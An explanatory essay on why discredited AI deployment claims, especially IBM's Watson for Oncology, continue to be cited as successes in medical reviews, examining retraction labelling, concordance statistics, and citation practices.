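# Why failed AI deployments keep being cited as successes

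## What counts as a failed deployment, and what a citation to one can mean

Articles about artificial intelligence often contain deployment claims, which are published statements that an AI system worked or brought a benefit in real use. Some of these claims are later discredited, yet authors keep citing them, sometimes for years, as evidence that the technology works. A failed deployment is a system that did not do in real use what its promoters claimed, or whose claimed benefit rested on evidence that a journal or an author later withdrew.

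In a recent example, *Current AI technologies in cancer diagnostics and treatment* (Tiwari, Mishra and Kuo, 2025) lists Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that suggested treatments to cancer doctors, as "Used in hospitals globally". The entry is in a large table comparing AI systems for planning cancer treatment. IBM had ended the program more than three years earlier, on January 7, 2022, according to *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations* (Duwe, Mercier and colleagues, 2024). That paper gives no source for the exact day, but the year fits with IBM's sale of its Watson Health business to a private equity firm, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* places in 2022.

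The four words are out of date, and they also appear in a column headed "Clinical Validation Status", although the presence of software in a hospital doesn't validate it. The neighbouring cell contains a claim that the program's recommendations resemble those of oncologists in more than 90% of cases. The row's only citation is a 2019 study in which Zhou and colleagues compared Watson's advice with clinical practice in China. A comparison in one country cannot show where else hospitals use a product, especially six years later. The phrase was once partly true. In Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, reporters from the health news outlet STAT described the program's use in hospitals from South Korea to Slovakia, but found that only a few dozen had adopted it.

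### Three kinds of failure

A journal may retract the paper behind a deployment claim, formally notifying readers that they should no longer rely on it. Preprints, which authors post online before peer review, have no journal to retract them. A preprint can instead be withdrawn, meaning removed from the archive, which usually keeps a page marked as withdrawn.

Retractions are the most clearly documented kind of failure. The Committee on Publication Ethics, a body that advises journals, asks publishers to label retracted papers and keep them accessible. Hsiao and Schneider (2022) note in *Continued use of retracted papers* that its 2019 guidelines also ask for a link between the paper and the retraction notice in every online version. But in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, only 98 of 120 sampled papers carried a clear label in at least one publicly available version.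 Labelling also varies by database. In an earlier comparison that Hsiao and Schneider cite, the medical databases PubMed and Ovid MEDLINE labelled all 150 retracted papers in the sample, while EBSCO CINAHL labelled none.

A system may also fail in use without the paper about it being retracted. The journal may have no reason to act if there was no misconduct and the system did well on its developer's data but badly on patients elsewhere. Wong and colleagues tested a widely deployed commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a large US hospital cohort. According to *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems*, they found that it performed substantially worse than its developer had claimed, with risk estimates that matched real outcomes poorly and many false alarms. Their study is a published refutation, meaning a citable paper that shows an earlier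 claim does not hold but does not retract it. Readers can find a refutation if they search for one, but publishers do not routinely link it to the earlier paper. Someone who follows a reference from a review article to that paper may therefore see no warning.

Silent discontinuation is the end of a system's use or sale without a public, citable account of why. It leaves the least evidence, though there is sometimes a product notice. IBM's support page for another Watson product, Watson Content Analytics, says that it left the market on April 15, 2015 and that standard support ended on September 30, 2019. A similar page for Watson Explorer lists its withdrawal date as April 14, 2026. These pages show whether a product is still on sale, but they contain only dates and announcement numbers, and a doctor reading a journal article would have to think to look for them on a vendor's support site.

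When a firm shuts down a product, the claim that hospitals use it now becomes false. The claim that it was beneficial may still be true, since firms also drop working products because of costs or a change of owner. Showing that this claim was false too requires separate evidence.

One system can fail in more than one of these ways. While hospitals were still using Watson for Oncology, STAT reported, based on internal IBM documents, that some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect. IBM disputed parts of the reporting and later ended the program. Authors still cite studies of how well the system agreed with doctors.

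Anyone who wants to rely on a deployment claim therefore needs to check whether the cited paper still stands and whether the system it describes is still in use. Hsiao and Schneider recommend checking the paper with tools that draw on data from Retraction Watch, an organisation that tracks retractions. To check the system, a reader has little more than search engines, old news stories and vendors' websites.

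### From trial report to review article

Many readers never see the original study. They read its claim in a review article, which summarises a large number of studies. The review by Tiwari and colleagues, for example, cites more than 230 works. One early study of Watson for Oncology is easy to trace from trial to review.

Manipal Hospitals, in India, had recently adopted the program, and its doctors compared the program's advice with the decisions of their own tumour board, a group of 12 to 15 oncologists who met weekly to review cases. S.P. Somashekhar, who led the study and chaired the hospital's cancer centre, said in ecancer's *IBM Watson for Oncology shows high degree of concordance with physician recommendations* that the team wanted to know how the program would affect daily practice. The team presented its results at a breast cancer symposium in 2016, and reviewers took the numbers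 from that presentation.

The reviews do not all give the same numbers. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* reports an overall agreement of 90% for the study of 638 breast cancer patients. Tiwari and colleagues report 73% for a study of 638 cases by the same team. Both reviews put agreement at about 80% for patients whose cancer had not spread and 45% for patients whose cancer had. An overall rate has to lie between the rates of the two groups that make it up, so 73% is possible, but 90% is not unless it uses a looser definition of agreement. Someone who read only one of the reviews would not know that the other gives a different overall rate.

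Concordance is the share of cases in which a system's recommendation agrees with that of human experts. Watson for Oncology sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and researchers could count a doctor's choice as a match even if the program had only listed it "for consideration". *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* gives a total concordance of 85% for one study of advanced lung cancer. About 35 percentage points of that came from treatments the program recommended, and about 50 from treatments it listed "for consideration". Concordance also differs by disease, ranging from 12% to 96% across several cancers in *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries*.

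Even perfect concordance would not mean that patients benefited. If the doctors would have chosen the same treatment anyway, the program did not change the treatment, though it may have saved time. In the Manipal study it took 40 seconds per case, compared with 12 to 20 minutes by hand. When the program and the doctors disagree, concordance does not show which was right. Xu and colleagues, whose 2019 breast cancer study The Hospitalist covered, made this point in defence of the program after finding that oncologists agreed with it about half the time. The point applies equally to studies that found high concordance.

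Some reviewers also do a meta-analysis, which pools the numerical results of earlier studies into one estimate. A failed study does more damage there than in an ordinary review, where a reviewer can remove it by deleting a sentence, because its patients remain in the pooled estimate until someone recalculates it.

Later authors then cite the review instead of the trial, and readers may lose track of the original. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier case study that followed one retracted medical paper through two generations of citations. After the retraction, authors described its methods or results in 35 articles. The researchers found 161 citations to those articles, and in 23 of them the citing authors relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. Those authors could not have caught the problem by checking their own reference lists for retractions, because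 the retracted paper was not on them.

### Four uses of a citation

Citing a failed deployment is not a mistake in itself. Everything depends on the citation context, the sentence or passage around a citation, which shows what the author uses it for. Suppose that a researcher named Hale reported in 2019 that a hospital sepsis alarm called Larkspur reduced deaths, and that hospitals later gave it up because it did not. (Hale and Larkspur are both invented.) Other authors might cite Hale in any of these ways:

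- As proof of benefit: "AI already saves lives on hospital wards; Hale found that Larkspur cut sepsis deaths by a fifth."
- As an example of a method: "Like Hale, we trained our model on hourly vital signs."
- As history: "Larkspur, which Hale described in 2019, was one of the first sepsis alarms to go on sale."
- As a warning: "Hale reported fewer deaths with Larkspur, but hospitals that bought it saw no change, and buyers should insist on a local test."

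Only the citation as proof of benefit is an error. Hourly vital signs may be good training data regardless of what happened to Larkspur, and the sentences about its history and its failure are true. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* both cite Watson for Oncology as a warning, so a count of all citations to the program would combine these errors with attempts to correct them.

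Real sentences are harder to sort than invented ones. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a later review, describes Watson for Oncology in the present tense: "The system generates ranked treatment options". Readers who know that IBM dropped the product will take this as a description of how it used to work, but others will assume that it still runs. Table cells are even harder to sort, because they have no surrounding argument to help readers guess the author's purpose. Hsiao and Schneider count a table cell as a citation context only if the cell contains a citation. Tiwari and colleagues put their references in a separate column, so the cell "Used in hospitals globally" would not count under that rule, even though the reference is for the whole row.

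An author can also admit a failure and keep the claim. Hsiao and Schneider quote a passage on lung cancer in which the writers acknowledge that a study of a blood marker was retracted, then add that other published evidence supports the same findings. This is reasonable if the other evidence is good.

### What researchers have and have not counted

Large citation studies exist for retracted papers, mostly in biomedicine. Hsiao and Schneider's covers 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed and about 169,000 citations to them. A post-retraction citation is one published after the cited paper was retracted. Hsiao and Schneider counted these only from the year after the retraction, because publication can take months and an author may have cited the paper in good faith. Where they could examine the context of a post-retraction citation, the citing authors acknowledged the retraction only 5.4% of the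 time. In a narrower field, *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 621 of the 792 retracted articles with any citations were cited at least once after retraction.

Even these studies do not quite measure citation as proof of benefit. Hsiao and Schneider sorted citations into 11 purposes, including "related work", "use" and "example of problematic science", but only for the 722 contexts in which authors acknowledged the retraction. They did not sort the rest, where one would expect most of the errors to be. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, examined 238 documents that cited retracted articles and found the vast majority of the citations positive. But a citation can be positive without claiming a benefit, as when an author approvingly borrows a method. Sorting citations also takes a good deal of judgment. When a second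 person classified 100 of Hsiao and Schneider's contexts, the two coders reached a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Nobody seems to have done a comparable count for failed AI deployments, so we don't know how often authors cite them as successes. One reason is that no tag marks papers whose systems later failed or left the market. Hsiao and Schneider, by contrast, could search PubMed for a "retracted publication" tag and get a list of papers, nearly all with a retraction year. Without a date, it is hard even to decide which citations came too late.

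The biomedical rate is not a reliable estimate for AI, and it could be too high or too low. A system that disappears quietly leaves less of a warning than a retracted paper does, which suggests that mistaken citations are more common in AI. But Hsiao and Schneider note that authors acknowledge notorious retractions more often than obscure ones, and some AI failures have been very public. The evidence for AI consists of individual cases, which can show that the error happens and sometimes how, but not how common it is.

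Five views of the problem are worth testing against this evidence, and more than one may be right. Authors may not know that the claim has failed, because no warning reached them. They may have cited the work without checking when they could easily have found a warning, perhaps by copying a reference from someone else's list. Journals, companies and funders may reward good news, which gives authors little reason to look for failures. Abandoned systems may leave no record that an author could find or cite. Or the harm may be small, because most of these citations appear in background passages and the conclusions don't depend on them.

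## Watson for Oncology in medical reviews, 2017 to 2026

Watson for Oncology is a good first case for testing these views because reporters followed it for years and doctors published more than two dozen studies of it. It grew out of Watson, a machine IBM built to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings, the show's best human player, and the next day IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia. David Ferrucci, the scientist behind the machine, warned colleagues that it could match word patterns and answer trivia but might well fail a second-grade reading test. According to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), customers still wanted a Watson of their own, but IBM had little to sell them. Executives chose to focus on health care, starting with cancer.

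### How doctors in New York trained it

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. A doctor or nurse elsewhere typed in a patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson", and the program showed possible treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), alongside journal articles. A STAT investigation, reprinted by Scientific American in 2017, found that the colours came from a couple of dozen Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors, who told the program what to recommend for each kind of patient, and that the articles were only background. IBM had promoted the program as a machine that sifted huge amounts of data for new insights.

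The reporters sat in on a training session for bladder cancer with five IBM engineers and three oncologists. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The options were removing the bladder, which the surgeon said seldom cures such patients, or more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation oncologist said they didn't have a trial to support every decision, which made it hard to know which treatments to mark green, as recommended, but the doctors chose one anyway.

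In later sessions the team would feed in real cases from the hospital. The program learned only from which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred, not from whether those patients lived or died. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this a "very unapologetic bias" and argued that smaller hospitals would gain from Memorial Sloan Kettering's long experience, especially with rare cancers. His argument is reasonable, but weaker in countries with different drugs and patients. The training also went out of date quickly. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed worldwide within a week of one conference presentation, and that the team could not update Watson that fast.

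Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of only two US hospitals to have adopted the program by then, the reporters watched it recommend a chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. One of the oncologists said that the accompanying articles made him more confident in the choice, but that he had learned nothing new from Watson.

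### MD Anderson and the leaked documents

Watson for Oncology is easy to confuse with the Oncology Expert Advisor, a separate IBM project with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The Advisor was supposed to read patients' records and the scientific literature, then recommend treatments at the bedside. It had trouble processing doctors' notes, and when the hospital switched to a new records system, Watson could not access the data. MD Anderson shut the project down after four years and $62 million, according to a public audit that Lohr cites. Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system* quotes a Forbes breakdown in which $39.2 million went to IBM and $21.2 million to the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers.

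The same page confuses two projects by describing MD Anderson's as an attempt to develop "its own IBM Watson for Oncology". IBM told STAT that the two were separate efforts. MD Anderson's failure is good evidence that medical records are hard for a machine to read, but not that Watson for Oncology gave bad advice. Citing it as evidence of bad advice is also a misuse, the opposite of citing a failure as a success.

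The evidence that Watson for Oncology gave bad advice comes from internal IBM documents that STAT described in July 2018. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* reports that the advice was blamed in the documents on how IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering trained the software, using a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data and the recommendations of a few specialists. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018) adds that IBM executives knew about the flaws.

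According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), IBM said that the recommendations were based on data from real patients, and that the program covered 13 cancers and was used by 230 hospitals. The two accounts of the data conflict, but the bladder cancer session suggests that each may be partly right, since the doctors there began with invented scenarios and planned to add real cases later. It is unclear how much of each went into the finished product.

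### When IBM stopped selling it

The best evidence that IBM ended Watson for Oncology is Lohr's article in the New York Times of July 16, 2021. Lohr reports that IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics, a related product for matching tumour mutations to treatments, at the end of 2020 and "also shelved" Watson for Oncology. The article doesn't say when IBM shelved Watson for Oncology, but it had clearly done so by July 2021. Advisory Board's summary of the article, *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?*, uses the word "discontinued".

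Duwe and colleagues give a date of January 7, 2022, about six months later. Both dates could be right if IBM first stopped selling the program and then switched it off for its remaining customers. IBM had planned something similar for Watson for Drug Discovery in 2019, when a spokesperson said it would stop marketing that product but continue to serve the companies already using it, according to *IBM stops development, sales of Watson for Drug Discovery* in Becker's Hospital Review.

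An official withdrawal notice would settle when sales and support ended, because IBM's notices for other Watson products list the two dates separately. IBM does not seem to have published one for Watson for Oncology, perhaps because the program ran in the cloud and the other products were licensed software. IBM had stopped selling the program by July 2021 and, if Duwe and colleagues are right, ended it altogether in January 2022. The discontinuation was almost silent, since newspapers reported it but IBM apparently published no explanation. Francisco Partners, which bought the rest of Watson Health in 2022, turned it into a company called Merative that June.

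### What the studies counted

Nearly all the research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, typically for patients whose treatment doctors had already decided.

Watson's overall rate of agreement with doctors can depend heavily on the mix of patients. In Manipal's study of 638 breast cancer patients, the early rates were 73% overall, 80% for cancer that had not spread and 45% for metastatic cancer. These figures imply that about one patient in five had metastatic disease, because 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 45 = 73. With the same program and the same doctors, a hospital where half the patients had metastatic disease would have reported 62.5%.

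In January 2018 the overall figure became 93%. According to Healthcare Weekly, IBM presented this as a rise in the program's accuracy since 2017. But the number of patients was still 638. If they were the same people, the program's advice, the doctors' choices, or the rule for what counts as a match must have changed, and only a change in the advice could be an improvement in the program.

The 93% also has two parts. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review published in July 2026, splits it into 62% for treatments that the program recommended and 31% for those it listed "for consideration". The same review has similar breakdowns for other studies, and the size of the second part varies enormously:

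| Patients | Number | "Recommended" | "For consideration" | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, India | 638 | 62% | 31% | 93% |
| Breast cancer, China | 1,301 | 25.1% | 44.3% | 69.4% |
| Colorectal cancer, South Korea | 656 | 48.9% | 16.9% | 65.8% |
| Prostate cancer, South Korea | 201 | 53.2% | 20.4% | 73.6% |
| Thyroid cancer, South Korea | 207 | 77% | under 1% | 77% |

There is a case for counting both categories, because the orange "for consideration" category is for potentially suitable alternatives, and good doctors often see more than one reasonable treatment. The combined rate fairly measures how rarely the program contradicts doctors, but it greatly overstates how often the program picks the same treatment, since every option added to the orange list makes a match more likely.

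*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. In the seven studies with complete counts, which covered 1,738 patients, Watson recommended the doctors' choice of treatment in 959 cases (55%) and listed it "for consideration" in 503 (29%). It advised against the doctors' choice in 166 cases (10%) and did not offer that treatment in 110 (6%). Agreement was therefore 55% if only recommended treatments are counted, or 84% if those listed "for consideration" are included.

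The abstract of the meta-analysis gives a pooled rate of 81.52% just after the figure of 2,463 patients, but that rate comes from eight studies with 1,807 patients. It excludes the South Korean study of 656 people with colorectal cancer, for which the pooled data did not separate "for consideration" from outright disagreement. Including that study at the 65.8% in the table above would lower the pooled rate to about 77%.

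The choice of figure for the Manipal patients matters even more, because they make up over a third of the 1,807. The meta-analysis uses the 93% agreement reported in the 2018 paper. Using the earlier 73% instead would lower the overall rate from 81.52% to about 74%. Any single number also hides large differences between diseases. In the pooled data, agreement was 91% for stage I to III breast cancer but 42% for stage IV stomach cancer.

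The July 2026 review covers 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, which were considered too different to pool, and gives a range of agreement from 23.2% to 95.83%. The highest figure comes from a Chinese study that included only 24 women with ovarian cancer, 23 of whom received a treatment that counted as a match. The lowest comes from 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea. But the same Chinese study also included 42 people with stomach cancer, and the review's own table puts agreement for them at 11.9%. If the range includes a group as small as the 24 women, it should also include the stomach cancer patients and start at about 12%.

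Some of the missing low results may never have reached a journal. A Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy the program, and its study was unpublished when STAT described it in 2017. A hospital has little reason to spend months writing about a product it rejected, unlike one that has the data and needs to justify buying it. According to the July 2026 review, studies with low agreement may be underrepresented. Zhou and colleagues did not test for this because the usual tests are of little use with fewer than ten studies.

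IBM's involvement in the studies is a related concern. By September 2017, every study but one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among its authors, or both, according to Scientific American. All of them were conference abstracts at that point. For later papers, the tables of studies in the meta-analysis and in the July 2026 review list country, cancer type and number of patients, but not funding or the authors' employers. Customers and employees can do honest research, and some of the studies from hospitals using the program found low agreement, but a reader of either work cannot tell which results came from people with a stake in the product.

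### Why agreement is not benefit

Because of how Memorial Sloan Kettering trained it, the program repeated the preferences of doctors at that one New York hospital. Concordance studies in places such as Bangalore and Seoul could therefore show how closely local doctors' choices resembled those made in New York, but not what happened to the patients.

Agreement can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. In the study of South Korean colorectal patients, doctors adopted newer biologic drugs after insurance began to cover them. The program kept recommending older chemotherapy, and agreement in metastatic disease fell from 64.2% to 20.3%. Neither figure shows how good the program's advice was. Among Chinese patients with metastatic breast cancer, about 40% of the disagreements arose because the program recommended drugs that were not yet available in China. In *IBM’s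 stalled ambitions with Watson show AI isn’t elementary* (IMD, 2022), Carlos Cordon and Amin Kaboli name this kind of variation between settings as an obstacle to using AI successfully.

A few studies found longer survival among patients whose treatment matched the program's advice, but differences in age and health may explain some of the difference. In a study of 235 Chinese patients with stomach cancer, those whose treatment matched lived 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. Two studies of colorectal cancer also found better survival when treatment matched. Doctors often choose gentler treatments for people who are old or frail, and the program did not always allow for this. Such patients are more likely to receive treatment that differs from the program's advice, and more likely to die early whatever their treatment.

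This can produce a large survival gap even if the advice is worthless. In a hypothetical group, 100 fit patients live 30 months on average and 100 frail ones live 12, regardless of treatment. If the program agrees with the doctors on 90 of the fit patients and 30 of the frail ones, those 120 patients will live 25.5 months on average and the other 80 about 14. In the stomach cancer study, concordance still predicted survival after adjustment for other factors, which makes the result somewhat stronger. However, researchers can adjust only for what they recorded, and a doctor's sense that a patient is too weak for a treatment often isn't in the data. The July 2026 review calls concordance a limited surrogate for clinical value.

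A better test would be whether doctors decide differently when they have the program, which one US study examined using 88 breast cancer cases. Agreement rose from 62.5% to 87.9% among oncologists new to breast cancer and stayed at 80.8% among specialists. The July 2026 review describes this in its text as closer agreement with expert decisions, which would be evidence that the program is useful to hospitals without specialists, but its table lists the same percentages as agreement with Watson. If the table is right, the study showed mainly that inexperienced doctors tend to accept a computer's suggestion, which would help patients only when the suggestion was good.

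The most direct evidence would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without the program and compared their outcomes. IBM had run no clinical trials when STAT investigated in 2017. Andrew Norden, who had recently left a senior health job at the company, dismissed the idea that it should have done so before selling the product, asking whether anyone had ever run a randomized trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because the effect of a parachute is enormous, and nearly everyone would die without one. When a program mostly suggests what doctors already planned to do, any benefit is likely to be small, and trials are designed to detect small benefits. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher, offered a commercial explanation for the lack of trials: hospitals were already buying the program, so a trial could do little for sales, and a poor result would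 hurt the whole company.

### How reviews from 2024 to 2026 describe it

Recent authors disagree about whether Watson for Oncology is an example of success or failure. The reviews discussed here are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each description is. Duwe and colleagues note that the program ended, and two other articles already mentioned cite it as a warning, so a researcher in these years could have learned of the failure from medical journals alone.

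Tiwari and colleagues, in June 2025, describe the program inconsistently. They write in one table that hospitals use it "globally", but in an earlier table, on genetics, they give its status as "Used in select hospitals". The 73% in their main text is also hard to reconcile with the later table's figure of more than 90%. The study they cite for the higher figure appears to be the Chinese one that found 11.9% agreement for stomach cancer. Only ovarian cancer, of the seven cancers studied, had agreement above 90%. The breakdown in the July 2026 review works out to about 64% agreement across all 362 patients.

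The table on genetics also contains a stronger claim. Under "Performance Benchmark", the entry for Watson is "Improved treatment recommendations", a claim of benefit that concordance studies cannot support.

Goda and Abdel-Aziz are more careful in *Exploiting artificial intelligence in precision oncology* (December 2025), which describes the program mostly in the past tense. They report the wide spread of results in the Chinese study and repeat the suggestion that differences between China and the US in disease rates and available treatments explain it. The passage doesn't mention that the product was no longer on sale. For what appears to be the same study, they put agreement above 80% for breast cancer and at 64% for colon cancer, while the July 2026 review gives 64.2% and 40%. At least one of the reviews must contain a copying error or use a different definition of agreement.

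The July 2026 review is the most thorough of the group on the evidence and is frank about its weaknesses. However, the body of the article never mentions that IBM had dropped the program about five years earlier. This omission matters because Watson accounts for 26 of the 59 studies in the review and roughly 40% of the patients. The review recommends that developers adapt such systems to local guidelines and keep them up to date, but much of its evidence concerns a product that nobody can update any more. The studies may still hold useful lessons for other systems, but a hospital choosing software in 2026 would want to know that Watson is not available.

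The paper also credits the program with a benefit that its own table does not support. According to the discussion, the program "modestly improved alignment with recommended care in colorectal cancer", but the table shows guideline adherence rising from 38.9% to 47.4%, with a P value of 0.402. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would still appear by chance about 40% of the time. The table also describes the comparison as before and after the introduction of team meetings, so even if the improvement was real, it is not clear that Watson was the cause.

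The review's search method may explain why it omits the program's end. The search, run in February 2025, covered three medical databases and looked for studies that measured agreement or accuracy, excluding reviews, editorials and commentaries. Such a search will find published comparisons between Watson and a tumour board, but not a newspaper article about IBM's decision. It would also have excluded a review such as the one by Duwe and colleagues.

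## The view that authors do not know the claim has failed

The most charitable explanation for why failed AI deployments are cited as successes is that news of the failure rarely reaches authors, most of whom would not present a discredited claim as a success if they knew. For example, researchers who search only medical databases can work carefully and still never learn that IBM dropped its cancer program. Nearly all the evidence for this explanation comes from retracted papers.

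*Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2021) describes a fraudulent trial that favoured a combination of two blood pressure drugs over either drug alone. The Lancet retracted it in 2009. By January 2021 the paper had 932 citations, 173 of them from after the retraction, including 59 in reviews. One was a 2014 review from Cochrane, an organisation known for its strict methods. The reviewers used the trial's data without mentioning the retraction, and British and Australian clinical guidelines drew on their review. The reviewers had no obvious reason to include a trial they knew was fraudulent.

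### How a retraction notice gets lost

The journal first publishes a notice and labels the original article. The notice should have its own DOI, the permanent identifier that databases use to tell publications apart. But some publishers give the notice and the paper the same DOI, or delete the paper's record instead of updating it, according to *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), guidelines from the US standards organisation NISO. Publishers also fail to label some retracted papers on their own websites. In one comparison that Hsiao and Schneider cite, 88% of retracted papers' PDFs carried a label, and 74% of the papers had a link to the notice.

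Publishers also send data about their papers to Crossref, a shared registry whose Crossmark button lets readers check a paper's current status. Publishers choose from 12 terms to describe an update, but Crossref does not define them. EMBO Press uses "withdrawal" for a retraction that the authors requested, while Elsevier uses it for removing an accepted article before formal publication. A reader who sees only "withdrawal" cannot tell which happened.

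Databases such as PubMed then have to record the retraction. About five months after journals retracted a group of papers by one author, Medline, which supplies much of PubMed's content, had marked 94% of them as retracted. EMBASE, another large medical database, had marked 6%.

Retraction Watch's own database is more comprehensive, but it helps authors only if they check it or use software that does. Access has sometimes been a problem. In 2021 scite, which sells a tool for checking reference lists, expected to lose the data because of licensing restrictions.

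Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared this database with Crossref, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the publications that at least one of the four listed as retracted, 21% had no such label in another source that covered them. The label was missing for 32% of those in Scopus, 7% in Crossref and 4% in Web of Science. The researchers checked 201 items by hand and found that 57% were retracted papers and 29% were retraction notices, which some database had apparently listed as retracted papers by mistake. If those 201 are typical, the percentages for missing labels overstate how many retracted papers lack one. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, a later comparison of 11 databases, also reports low agreement.

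Even a perfect database helps only authors who check it again. Many researchers save papers in reference managers such as Zotero, EndNote and Mendeley, and may cite them years later without revisiting the journal's website. Zotero warns its users about retractions, but in 2021 Schneider's project was still calling for all other reference managers to do the same. A PDF saved before the retraction will not contain a notice of it. In a study of retracted articles in personal libraries and on non-publisher websites, only 26% contained any statement about the retraction.

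The journal that receives the new manuscript has the last chance to catch the citation. Most publishers do not systematically check reference lists for retracted papers, although software for this exists.

Schneider and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Publishers and databases should share consistent, timely and public information about retractions.
- They should agree on a common vocabulary.
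- Journals and institutions should coordinate retractions better, so that the process is quick and fair.
- Authors and editors should learn how corrections work and check a paper's status before citing it.

NISO developed the first of these into detailed guidelines for databases and websites, which should show a paper's status wherever readers view it, download it or format it for citation. The guidelines are voluntary and apply only once a journal has decided to retract, which can take years. In November 2026, the US National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* recommended that editors resolve most concerns within 25 weeks of learning about them. A faster decision would help authors who have not yet cited the paper, but it could not warn those who already had.

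These gaps make ignorance a plausible cause of the citations, but they do not prove it. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that studies establishing this "are still needed". The findings they review are mixed. One group of researchers found more citations after retraction when the notice was not freely available, but another found that a watermark on the journal's website made no apparent difference.

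### What authors write when they cite a retracted paper

The main evidence that authors do not know is Hsiao and Schneider's finding that 5.4% of 13,252 post-retraction citation contexts, from 9,122 papers, acknowledged the retraction. They searched for word fragments such as "retract" and "withdr" in the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side, and for references to the retraction notice. This search would miss an author who wrote only that a paper "turned out to be fraudulent", so the true rate may be a little higher. It is unlikely to be much higher, since the rates in most smaller studies of ordinary retractions are also below 10%.

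Hsiao and Schneider also conclude that retraction did not change how authors cited the papers. They base this on where the citations appear, not on their wording. Citations clustered near the beginning and end of articles both before and after retraction. The shifts were small, with the share in methods sections falling from 7.3% to 5.1% and the share in introductions rising from 24.5% to 29.8%. Authors may have relied on the papers slightly less for techniques and more for background. But a citation's position does not show whether the author is praising the study or condemning it.

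If most authors had known about the retractions, one would expect a bigger change than this. Still, an author who doesn't mention a retraction may know about it. Some may believe the finding is correct anyway, or not want to add a sentence explaining what went wrong. Counting citations cannot separate these authors from those who never saw the notice, so the RetractoBot project, which emails people who have cited retracted papers, asked them directly.

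### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps every past version of its pages, so researchers can see when editors added a citation and how long they took to fix it. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 citations to 833 retracted papers on the English-language site. Editors had added 51.5% of the citations before the retraction and 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The other 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

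For the citations that needed fixing, the median time to correction was 3.68 years, counted from the retraction or from the day an editor added the citation, whichever came later. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. In October 2024, when the data ended, 278 of the 845 faulty citations (32.9%) were still uncorrected.

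These times are long partly because the researchers counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the article's main text. A program called RetractionBot labels retracted papers in the reference list, but Shi and colleagues did not count those labels because many readers never look there. Some of the citations they counted as uncorrected therefore did have a warning.

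The bot also provides some of the best evidence that people act once they know. After it flagged a citation, editors corrected it at about 2.3 times the rate for unflagged citations, after adjustment for other features of the paper and page. The number of people who had edited the page made no significant difference. The study was observational, so the flagged citations may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. But the result fits the idea that editors are willing to fix these citations and lack only a warning about the specific one.

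The 237 citations that editors added without a warning after the retraction are harder to explain, because a notice already existed. Shi and colleagues suggest that the editors used old PDFs, in which case they would not have seen the notice, or copied references from other works, in which case they may never have opened the paper. Editors were also slower to correct papers with many academic citations, perhaps because they hesitated to challenge a source that seemed authoritative.

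In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek, who studies Wikipedia at the University of Michigan, points out that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the scientific papers Wikipedia cites. Shi replies that the share is low because retractions are rare everywhere. His reply is convincing at least for the health sciences, where retracted papers were more than three times as likely as other papers to appear on Wikipedia.

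### Retracted AI papers

Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan's *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (2026) is the closest thing to a citation study of failed AI research. It covers 335 retracted journal articles about AI, identified through a Scopus search in April 2025, and 46.3% of the retractions dated from 2023. The median time from publication to retraction was 550 days, so readers typically had about a year and a half to cite a paper before any retraction notice existed.

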